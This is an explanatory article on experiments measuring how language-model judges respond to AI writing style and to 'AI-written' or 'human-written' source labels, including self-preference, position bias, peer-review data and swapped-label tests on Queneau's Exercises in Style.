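# How "AI-written" labels and AI writing style affect the judgments of language models

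## How can a preference for AI style be told apart from a reaction to an "AI-written" label?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to score texts or choose between them. Researchers use LLM judges to compare chatbots and to produce training signals for new models. Others use them to grade essays, screen job applications and review code. The practice spread because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

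Many of the texts that language models judge are now written by language models too. A judge can favor or disfavor these texts because of their style or because of information in the prompt about their author. Experimenters try to separate the two effects by adding, removing or swapping source labels (statements, shown with a text, about who or what wrote it) while keeping the text itself unchanged.

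### Scoring one text, choosing between two

In single-text scoring, the judge rates one text at a time, often on a scale from 1 to 10. In a two-text choice, it picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that choices need a separate comparison for every pair, so the work grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring takes less work, but they note that it may miss small differences between two good texts, and that scores tend to shift when the judge model is replaced.

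*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents LLM judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P generates the evaluation E from the item being judged, x, combined with a context C, which holds the instructions and the rest of the prompt. Style and quality are properties of x, and a source label is part of C, so an experimenter can change either x or C while holding the other fixed.

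### Why a bare preference is ambiguous

Suppose a judge picks the AI-written essay over the human-written one in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge may favor habits of AI prose that have little to do with merit, or the AI essays may be better. The judge may also be responding to who it thinks wrote each essay, whether that belief comes from a label or from the prose.

Early work on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own text more than the text's quality warrants, faced this problem. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave its own answers one 25% higher. They did not call this a bias, because their data were limited and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add in *Are LLM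 Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' preference for their own answers was justified. They used tasks with an answer key (mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and code) and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But in the pairs where its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. A single preference rate would have hidden this serious fault, because the model's preference for its own answers was mostly justified.

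Essays, stories and health advice have no answer key, so nobody can use one to check whether a preference is justified. An experimenter can still hold quality constant by comparing judgments of the same text under different labels.

### The three label conditions

The usual experiment takes a set of human-written and AI-written texts and runs the judge on them in three conditions:

- In the **blind condition**, the prompt contains the texts and no source label.
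- In the **true-label condition**, the prompt names each text's real source.
- In the **swapped-label condition**, the prompt names a false source, so that the AI text appears as human work and the human text as AI work.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran three conditions on literary passages, which they called blind, open-label and counterfactual. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) formally define a judge as "cue-invariant" if Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X), where X is the fixed texts, C is cues that carry no evidence about them, and r is the verdict. This means that changing the label does not change the distribution of verdicts.

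The assumption that a source label carries no evidence is debatable. A judge that cannot check a medical claim might reasonably give some weight to who made it. The assumption is much safer when the judge must decide which of two passages better fits a given style, because the text contains everything needed to answer.

The text effect is the difference in scores between AI-written and human-written texts in the blind condition. It combines the effects of style and quality, and may also include the effect of a guess about the author. The label effect is the difference between scores for the same text under different labels. Differences in quality cannot produce it, because the words are identical. The true-label condition compares AI texts labeled as AI with human texts labeled as human, so the difference in their scores includes both effects.

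An "AI-written" label can raise or lower a judgment, and psychologists have names for both tendencies in people. Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a human who performs equally well or worse. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person.

### The additive model, with a worked example

The simplest way to combine the parts is to add them:

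score = baseline + text effect + label effect + interaction

The baseline is the score in a reference case. The interaction is the difference between a label's effect on AI-written texts and its effect on human-written ones. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression of this form in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, but their labels distinguish the judge's own work from another model's, whereas most studies distinguish human work from AI work.

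In an invented example of how the model works, a judge scores one human text and one AI text out of 10. A human label raises either text's score by 0.1, and an AI label lowers it by 0.5.

| | No label | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| AI text | 6.4 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

With true labels, the human text scores 6.1 and the AI text scores 5.9, so an experimenter who ran only this condition would probably report a slight preference for human writing. With swapped labels, the human text scores 5.5 and the AI text scores 6.5.

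Comparing the two texts under the same label shows the effect of the text itself. The AI text leads by 6.5 − 6.1 = 0.4 under a human label and by 5.9 − 5.5 = 0.4 under an AI label, which matches the blind gap. The label has a separate effect, since changing it from AI to human raises the human text's score by 6.1 − 5.5 = 0.6 and the AI text's score by 6.5 − 5.9 = 0.6. The two effects add, so the AI text labeled human scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 higher than the human text labeled AI.

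The true-label gap of −0.2 is misleading because it combines two opposing effects. The judge favors the AI prose by 0.4, but the label lowers its score by 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. When the labels are swapped, the two effects add together, and the gap is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

The interaction in this example is zero. Suppose the AI label lowers the AI text's score by 0.8, perhaps because it draws attention to the text's mannerisms, and still lowers the human text's score by 0.5. The AI text's true-label score falls to 5.6 and its label effect rises to 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the human text. The difference of 0.3 is the interaction, so a single number no longer describes the label effect. Scales can also create interactions, because a text that already scores 9.9 out of 10 has almost no room for a bonus.

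The "No label" column also provides a baseline for measuring each label's effect separately. The 0.6 difference between the two labels splits into a bonus of 0.1 for the human label and a penalty of 0.5 for the AI label. Chae and colleagues used each judge's blind scores as a baseline in this way. However, any label might shift a score, regardless of its meaning. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which crossed true source with stated source, therefore included a placebo label, a meaningless tag in the same position and format.

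### What changes in a two-text choice

Swapping the labels in a two-text choice changes both texts' labels at once. If the choice is treated as a comparison of two hidden scores, the AI text in the example trails by 0.2 under true labels and leads by 1.0 under swapped ones, a swing of 1.2. Half of the swing comes from the human text, which loses the 0.1 bonus for a human label and takes the 0.5 penalty for an AI label. The other half comes from the AI text, which loses the penalty and gains the bonus. Because the choices reflect only the sum of the bonus and the penalty, they can't be used to measure each one separately.

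A blind round measures the preference between the texts themselves, 0.4 in favor of the AI text. But if both texts carry labels in the other rounds, the results don't separate a bonus for the human label from a penalty for the AI label. A judge that added 0.6 for a human label and subtracted nothing for an AI label would produce the same three gaps: 0.4 blind, −0.2 with true labels and 1.0 with swapped labels. Separating the two effects requires a blind baseline and tests with one label at a time, which single-text scoring provides directly. Labeling only one text of a pair might also work, but the judge may infer that a person wrote an unlabeled text shown beside one marked "AI-written".

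Asking judges to choose between texts also produces percentages, which are harder to compare across studies than points. Haverals and Martin take the share of pairs in which a judge picks the AI text under swapped labels and subtract the share under true labels. The result depends partly on how evenly matched the pairs are. A label effect of 0.6 points will change many choices between nearly equal texts but very few where one text is far better. A larger percentage shift in one study than in another therefore need not mean a stronger reaction to the label.

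### Order, chance and wording

Judges also show position bias, a tendency to favor a text because of where it appears in the prompt, regardless of style or authorship. Zheng and colleagues gave early judges pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 later judges. The first text's share of wins differed from one half by as little as 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B.

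A model can score low on that measure and still give unstable verdicts, because flips toward the first text and flips toward the second cancel in an average. MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model from March 2026, scored 0.020. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the same model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed in a harder set of pairs. The different test sets may also account for some of the contrast.

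The standard way to control for position bias is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only when the same text wins both times. Randomizing the order also works if the sample is large. Without either control, position bias can be mistaken for an effect of the text itself if the AI text always comes second. It can also hide a label effect, since a judge that always picks the first text will do so whatever the labels are. Position bias also affects single-text scoring. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges working from a rubric favor score options at particular positions in the list.

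Repeating each comparison deals with chance variation in the verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. Those models are old and the pairs were chosen to be close, so the rate probably overstates the noise in an ordinary experiment with a current judge. Repetition doesn't correct position bias, however. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every run and still clearly favored one position.

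The last of the usual precautions is to test more than one wording. When Yagubyan rephrased the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The wording of labels can also affect the verdict, because it can convey more than authorship. For example, labels that credit one passage to GPT-4 and the other to the French writer Raymond Queneau also tell the judge that one source is a commercial product and the other is a famous writer. Haverals and Martin used these as their main labels, but repeated their test with the plain pair "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human".

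## Do language models prefer AI-written text when no author is named?

In most tests so far, language models prefer AI-written text when no author is named, although the size of the preference varies widely with the kind of text and the model that wrote it. The main evidence comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), in which language models chose between two products, two research papers or two films from short descriptions. A person had written one description in each pair and a language model had written the other, and the prompt mentioned neither author.

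### The choice experiment

The human texts were 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models were both the writers and the choosers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. All five date from 2023 or 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. Every chooser saw every writer's texts, giving 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of text.

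The models that wrote the AI versions received different source material for each task. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and each model wrote a new description from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models received the full text without its abstract. They were also given a target length, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, they received only the title and year and relied on what they had learned in training, so their summaries may differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

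The choosers picked a product, a paper or a film rather than a piece of writing. An early version of the study, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), includes two of the prompts. In one, the task is to recommend one of two products to a client, even if they are more or less identical. In the other, it is to choose which paper belongs in a literature review. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item. Someone judging the prose could reasonably prefer the smoother description, but it would give a shopper little reason to expect a better product.

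To see whether people had the same preference, the researchers showed texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text. The assistants did not know who had written what and could answer that they had no preference. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the item with the AI-written description.

| Writer | Item | AI choosers | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
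| GPT-4 | Products | 89 | 36 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66 | 29 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56 | 57 | −1 |

Models and people disagreed most about products. People also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, but less strongly than the models did. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap between models and people.

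Because the two products in a pair were identical, even a slight tilt toward one style could produce a share as high as 89%.

Position bias pushes the shares in the other direction. Llama picked whichever product came first 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this bias favored neither kind of text, but it pulled the shares toward 50%. They give the example of a model that picks the first item regardless of content in 80% of cases and the AI-described item in 90% of the rest. Its measured share for AI text would be only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

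### Do models favor their own writing in particular?

Since the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each model favors its own texts beyond a general liking for AI prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three five-by-five tables of results from the study's public records, which hold 21,828 valid choices, and fitted the same equation to each:

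y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of choices in which chooser j picked writer i's text over the human one, and μ is the general level. The writer effect a_i is how attractive writer i's texts are to all choosers. The chooser effect b_j is how far chooser j leans toward AI text, whichever model wrote it. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium, and e_ij is the remainder. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

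For products that is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and +5.4 for films. Pooled over all three, it was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also reassigned the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the pooled premium each time. It was at least as large as the observed one in 17 cases, so chance could easily have produced the result. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so a premium of that size is unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points.

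Żatuchin calls the result a "shared taste", meaning that the models largely agree on which texts are attractive. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. The model that wrote the descriptions picked them more often than the other models did in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would give about 3.

Position bias could in principle have hidden a premium. Llama chose by position alone in 72% of the pairs that contained its own product descriptions, while the other choosers did so in an average of 26% of those pairs. This pulled the rate at which Llama chose its own descriptions toward 50%, so it seemed to favor them 19.5 points less than the other choosers did. When only the pairs in which a chooser picked the same text in both orders are counted, Llama favored them 1.9 points more. Mixtral's apparent preference for its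 own product descriptions shrank in the same way, from 12.1 points to 0.2. Żatuchin could make this comparison for only four combinations of writer and task. On average across the four, position decided about as many choices when a model judged its own text (42%) as when another model judged it (41%). Position bias therefore badly distorts the results for individual combinations, but there is no sign that it hides a general premium.

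Żatuchin, who runs Rankfor.AI, declares a commercial interest in the question. The company sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and a business can tune a single text for all models only if they prefer the same kind of writing, rather than each preferring its own. But the counts behind the analysis are public, so others can repeat it.

Other data sets do show an own-model or own-family effect. Żatuchin applied the same equation to a table from Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one AI-written passage, and found a premium of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes in answer to a question restates the answer the model would already give, so the model may prefer the passage because it agrees with that answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded self-judgment and looked for favoritism within model families,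 such as one Llama model judging another. According to Żatuchin, it found an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. The tables from Laurito and colleagues contain only one pair of models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for which the estimate was slightly negative.

### Is the AI text simply better?

The main objection to the study is that the models may have preferred better writing, which would not be a bias. Yu (2025) raised it in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the experiment. Language models write fluently and concisely, so human texts, especially by amateurs, may look less polished beside theirs even when the substance is the same. Yu asked for a comparison with expert human writing. Yu also questioned the study's comparison with discrimination by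 identity. Since no label named the author, the models may have responded to surface regularities of style without recognizing that an AI wrote the text.

In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that experts had probably written most of the human texts already, because online sellers often hire professionals for product descriptions and academics work hard on their abstracts. They also noted that they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. They conceded that the models may be reacting to style rather than identity, through a "halo effect" in which AI-style prose improves the impression of whatever it describes. In their view this is still an error, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product, and it harms human sellers just as much.

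The reply works well for products. In the early version of the study, people chose the human description over GPT-4's by 138 to 59, with 17 expressing no preference, so the models' preference didn't come from a quality that these readers valued. The objection is stronger for papers. People picked GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, so a good part of the models' 78% may reflect better abstracts. The early version also notes that an abstract is a sample of the paper's prose, so it is more reasonable to judge the paper by it.

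It also acknowledges that language models might be "superhuman" shoppers that pick up signals people miss. But both descriptions were of the same product, so there was no better product to detect. Trusting polished descriptions might still help models choose better products in a real market, if better sellers write better descriptions, but nobody has shown that it does.

The human comparison is the weakest part of the evidence. Only six people made the several hundred choices, so the choices are not independent, and one person with a strong dislike of sales talk could move an average by many points. The early version also counts "no preference" answers in the total, although the prompts did not offer the models that option. Leaving those answers out would raise the share of human choices favoring GPT-4's abstracts from 60% to about 65%, and its product descriptions from 28% to 30%. This would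 barely change the gap for products but would noticeably narrow the 17-point gap for abstracts. Both sides of the exchange called for larger and more varied groups of human judges.

### Quality controls in studies of self-preference

Researchers on self-preference have dealt with the same objection more thoroughly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models, which stood in for the true quality of the answers. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the judge's bias toward its own answer, their measure is the average of

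σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability of being chosen. The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it.

Subtracting the panel's preference can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, choosing them in 52.3% of pairs while the panel chose them in 54.5%. A comparison with Llama alone would have suggested mild self-preference, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs. Very small models strongly favored their own answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 favored its own answers by 41.7 points more than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion version.

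*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* adds a control for the judge's competence. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and will then often pick its own wrong answer by guessing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and asked the judge again. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own wrong answer over the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control, and about half of the earlier findings they rechecked remained statistically significant.

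The remaining effect varied between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers 23 points more than other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries about 18 points less than other models' inferior summaries. Żatuchin cites a similar split from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 judges on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight judges favored their own texts and nine disfavored them.

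These controls remove much of the apparent self-preference, but they do not show that models treat human writing fairly. Both compare AI texts with other AI texts, and the panel in *Beyond the Surface* consists of language models. If all models share a preference for AI-style prose, subtracting the panel's judgments from the judge's removes that preference from the result. The human assistants in the product experiment are a better check for this shared preference, though there were few of them.

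### Which features could carry the preference?

Laurito and colleagues did not analyze how their human and AI texts differed, but some possible explanations for the preference look weaker than others. Length cannot explain much of the result for abstracts, because the researchers kept the human and AI versions about equally long. For product descriptions, sales talk seemed a likely cause, because the first AI descriptions made bigger claims than the human ones. For the early version, the researchers therefore tried a second prompt that left out the product's title and no longer asked for a description attractive to buyers. On average across the eight models that made the choices, the preference for GPT-3.5's descriptions fell from 67% to 61%, but the preference for GPT-4's stayed at 83%.

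The models may also have penalized something in the human texts. Human prose can contain clues to the writer's class, nationality or ethnic background, and language models have known biases against some of these groups. AI prose mostly lacks such clues. Laurito and colleagues think that this probably accounts for part of the preference, but their data cannot show how much.

The explanation with the longest history is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

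perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i)

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4, as though each token were drawn from four equally likely options. The more predictable the text is to the model, the lower its perplexity.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the perplexity of texts with the scores that models and people gave them. The models scored low-perplexity texts higher than people did, whether or not the texts were their own. On this account, models score their own output higher because it is usually predictable to them. This could also explain why they would score other models' writing higher, since models learn from overlapping data and prose that is predictable to one will often be predictable to another.

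An experiment in *Beyond the Surface* provides similar evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same set of chat conversations. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. However, the evidence on perplexity itself is correlational. Predictable prose also tends to be clear and conventional, and a judge might reward those qualities more than people do, regardless of how familiar the text is.

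### Changing the style and keeping the content

Experimenters can test whether style causes this preference by editing the texts. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for the small Llama 3.1 8B in the attractive style, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5 7B in the humorous style. Style therefore accounted for a good part of the effect in these models, but not all of it.

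In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each answer. The models then judged pairs in which their own answer was wrong and another model's was right. In a separate prompt, they asked each judge which answer it had written. Judges tended to favor the wrong answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

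Next, a model outside the group of judges replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct competing answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy on these pairs rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and that of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. These shifts did not happen simply because the new words made the answers worse. Thirty human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The edits also affected the judges' verdicts much less when the answers came from two other models.

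It is less clear that the judges changed their verdicts because they no longer recognized their own answers. Kimi K2's self-recognition rate fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%. Mistral Small initially recognized its own answers just 8.3% of the time, yet its accuracy improved the most of the four additional judges for which Mahbub and Feng give figures. Familiarity would also explain the result, since the judge would usually have been less likely to write the substituted word than the original.

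The result of a second edit counts against both explanations. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. If self-preference depended only on style, it should have shrunk further. Instead, self-recognition and self-preference both rose. They conclude that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, which is naturally its own, and they call this effect shared belief.

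To test whether style or belief matters more, they also swapped the reasons, attaching the judge's prose to the rival's answer and vice versa. The three stronger models then moved toward the correct answer they had originally rejected, because it now came with reasoning in their own words. Style can evidently outweigh a model's earlier opinion. Belief probably matters less for product descriptions, where both texts report the same features and there is little to disagree about. Nobody has yet tried the synonym test on pairs of human and AI texts, so it is unknown whether such small cues also drive the general preference for AI prose.

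### LLM-assisted papers and LLM-assisted reviews

Scientific peer review offers a test outside the laboratory, because many authors and reviewers now use language models and reviewers see no label that tells them so. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed over 125,000 pairings of a paper with a review from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated the share of AI-generated text in each document from its vocabulary and called a document LLM-assisted if the share exceeded 15%. At one of the conferences, ICLR, the average ratings for 2024 and 2025 were:

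| | Human review | LLM-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

LLM-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference is the same kind of interaction as in the previous section, but with the type of reviewer in place of a label. On its face, it shows favoritism toward LLM-assisted papers. It barely changed when Sharma and colleagues allowed for differences between research fields (+0.376, 95% interval 0.221 to 0.532).

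Most of the effect disappeared in a comparison of reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one review of each type, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than the other reviews did, by 0.340 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 points for human papers. The difference of 0.096 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058).

Sharma and colleagues attribute the larger figure to paper quality, which they measured by the rating from one held-out human review. LLM-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether or not the papers are LLM-assisted, and hardly lenient toward strong ones. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited from this leniency more often. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the same-paper comparison within each of four quality levels, they found no significant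 differences.

Those last comparisons could easily have missed a modest effect, because each group contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers. A regression that compared different papers of similar quality did find extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers in the middle of the quality range. Other differences between the papers might explain that leniency, but real favoritism remains possible.

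Human reviewers who use a language model may overrule it, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write full reviews on its own. On a sample of ICLR submissions, its ratings exceeded human ratings by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and 1.62 points for human papers. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7. Ratings that uniform will exceed human ratings most on the weakest papers, and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. Among accepted ICLR papers, the gap was −0.04 points. It was about +0.02 at the other two conferences, whose public records are mostly of accepted papers.

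These results are consistent with the product experiment. A reviewer rates the research as well as the prose, and a paper could count as LLM-assisted even if a model wrote less than a fifth of its text. Style could therefore affect the verdict far less than it can affect a choice between two advertisements for the same product.

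## What happens when the labels on human and AI literary texts are swapped?

In an experiment on literary style, people and language models both chose an AI-written passage more often when it was labeled as human-written. The label shifted the models' choices about two and a half times as much as people's. Haverals and Martin posted the results in October 2025 as *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* and revised the paper in September 2026 under the title *The Human-Authorship Halo*.

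### Thirty versions of one story

The human texts come from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story ninety-nine times. A young man with a long neck quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and two hours later a friend tells him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation. Some follow a formal rule, like the sonnet and the haiku, and others imitate a way of talking, like the Cockney version.

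GPT-4 wrote a counterpart to each of Queneau's passages. The prompt contained only "Notation", the plain account that opens his book, and a short instruction such as "Rewrite the story in a Cockney dialect." The researchers deleted stray remarks to the user and changed nothing else, so some passages rework "Notation" much more than others. For the science fiction version, GPT-4 moved the story to a space station. For dog Latin, it mostly copied "Notation" and added endings to the English words ("busibus", "hatibus"). On average, its passages were about as long as Queneau's, but their vocabulary was more varied in 26 of the 30 styles.

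Each judge saw the name of a style, a short description of it, "Notation", and the two passages, and then chose the passage that better captured the style. Haverals and Martin did not ask which passage was better written or more enjoyable.

The study recruited 580 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 556 after removing those who timed out or failed attention checks. Each person judged five pairs in a single condition, so nobody in the blind group saw any mention of AI. The sample was unusually bookish: 98% had a university degree and 59% read every day.

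The 13 models came from eight companies and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged every pair three times in every condition. GPT-4 was not among them, so no model judged its own writing.

In the true-label condition, Queneau's passage was labeled "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and GPT-4's passage was labeled "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the swapped-label condition, the labels were switched. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to GPT-4's passage.

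| | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |

The title *Everyone Prefers Human Writers* refers to a preference for the human label rather than for the prose itself. Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. The models chose those passages less than a third of the time when the labels were correct, and nearly two-thirds of the time when the labels credited them to the human writer, Queneau. People also decided faster with labels, averaging about 90 seconds compared with 116 without, perhaps because they used the label as a shortcut.

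The published margins of error are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if a model's three answers to the same question were independent. But the direction of the effect hardly depends on them. All 13 models shifted their preferences toward the passage labeled as human, and each shifted more than people did on average. The models as a group shifted that way in 29 of the 30 styles, and people did in 25.

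### From percentages to log-odds

Percentage points are an awkward unit for comparing such shifts, because a rise from 50% to 60% takes less persuasion than a rise from 89% to 99%. Log-odds correct for this. If p is the share of choices that go to GPT-4's passage, then

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The result is 0 at 50%, positive above 50% and negative below it. Subtracting the blind value from the true-label and swapped-label values gives a penalty for GPT-4's passages under true labels and a bonus under swapped labels.

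| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | ln(0.553/0.447) = 0.213 | ln(0.494/0.506) = −0.024 |
| True labels | ln(0.478/0.522) = −0.088 | ln(0.298/0.702) = −0.857 |
| Swapped labels | ln(0.615/0.385) = 0.468 | ln(0.641/0.359) = 0.580 |
| Penalty (true labels minus blind) | −0.301 | −0.833 |
| Bonus (swapped labels minus blind) | 0.255 | 0.604 |
| Total shift | 0.556 | 1.437 |

Swapping the labels multiplied the odds of choosing GPT-4's passage by 4.21 for the models and 1.75 for people. In log-odds, the models' total shift was 2.6 times as large as people's (1.437 / 0.556), close to the ratio of 2.5 in percentage points (34.3 / 13.7). The ratios are similar because all six shares lie between about 30% and 65%, where log-odds rise almost in a straight line, by roughly 0.4 for every 10 points.

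Both passages carry labels, so the penalty and the bonus each combine the effects of the two labels. If those effects add, the penalty and the bonus should be the same size. They nearly are for people, but for the models the penalty is larger by 0.23. That difference has a standard error of about 0.15, assuming all the answers are independent, so it could be chance.

### What the averages hide

Haverals and Martin call the models' blind share of 49.4% essentially random selection, and take it to mean that the two sets of passages seemed equally good. Their results for individual styles contradict this. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose GPT-4's passage in five of the styles.

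| Style | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical analysis | 94.7 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| Mathematical | 79.5 | 43.6 | 97.4 |
| Cockney | 59.0 | 23.1 | 89.7 |
| Abusive | 33.3 | 5.3 | 71.8 |
| Hesitation | 0.0 | 10.5 | 10.3 |

The models had strong preferences about most of the texts, but these happened to cancel out, whereas a judge that chose at random would stay near 50% in every row. Labels changed the most choices where the passages were fairly evenly matched. In the hesitation style, the models never chose GPT-4's passage when the passages were unlabeled, and swapping the labels had no effect.

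Pooling such different styles also understates the label effect in log-odds, because many choices were too lopsided for a label to change. Averaging the shifts calculated for each style gives about 2.0 for the models and 0.6 for people, a ratio of more than 3. These averages are rough because each share is based on fewer than 40 choices.

Part of the gap between models and people may exist because the models chose more consistently in general. Without labels, the share of the models' choices that went to a style was on average 25 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 16 points for people. People may have disagreed more in their tastes, or some may have clicked carelessly, and either would weaken the measured effects of both the labels and the texts. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the models responded 2.5 times as strongly as people to the labels but were only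 about 1.5 times as decisive about the texts.

### Fourteen writers and fourteen judges

The AI texts in the first study all came from GPT-4, so the effect might have depended on something about that model's writing. In a second study, Haverals and Martin added GPT-4 to the original 13 models and had all 14 write versions of the 30 exercises. Each model then judged all 420 AI texts against Queneau's, once in each condition, which produced 17,596 valid judgments. The true labels named the model that had written the text.

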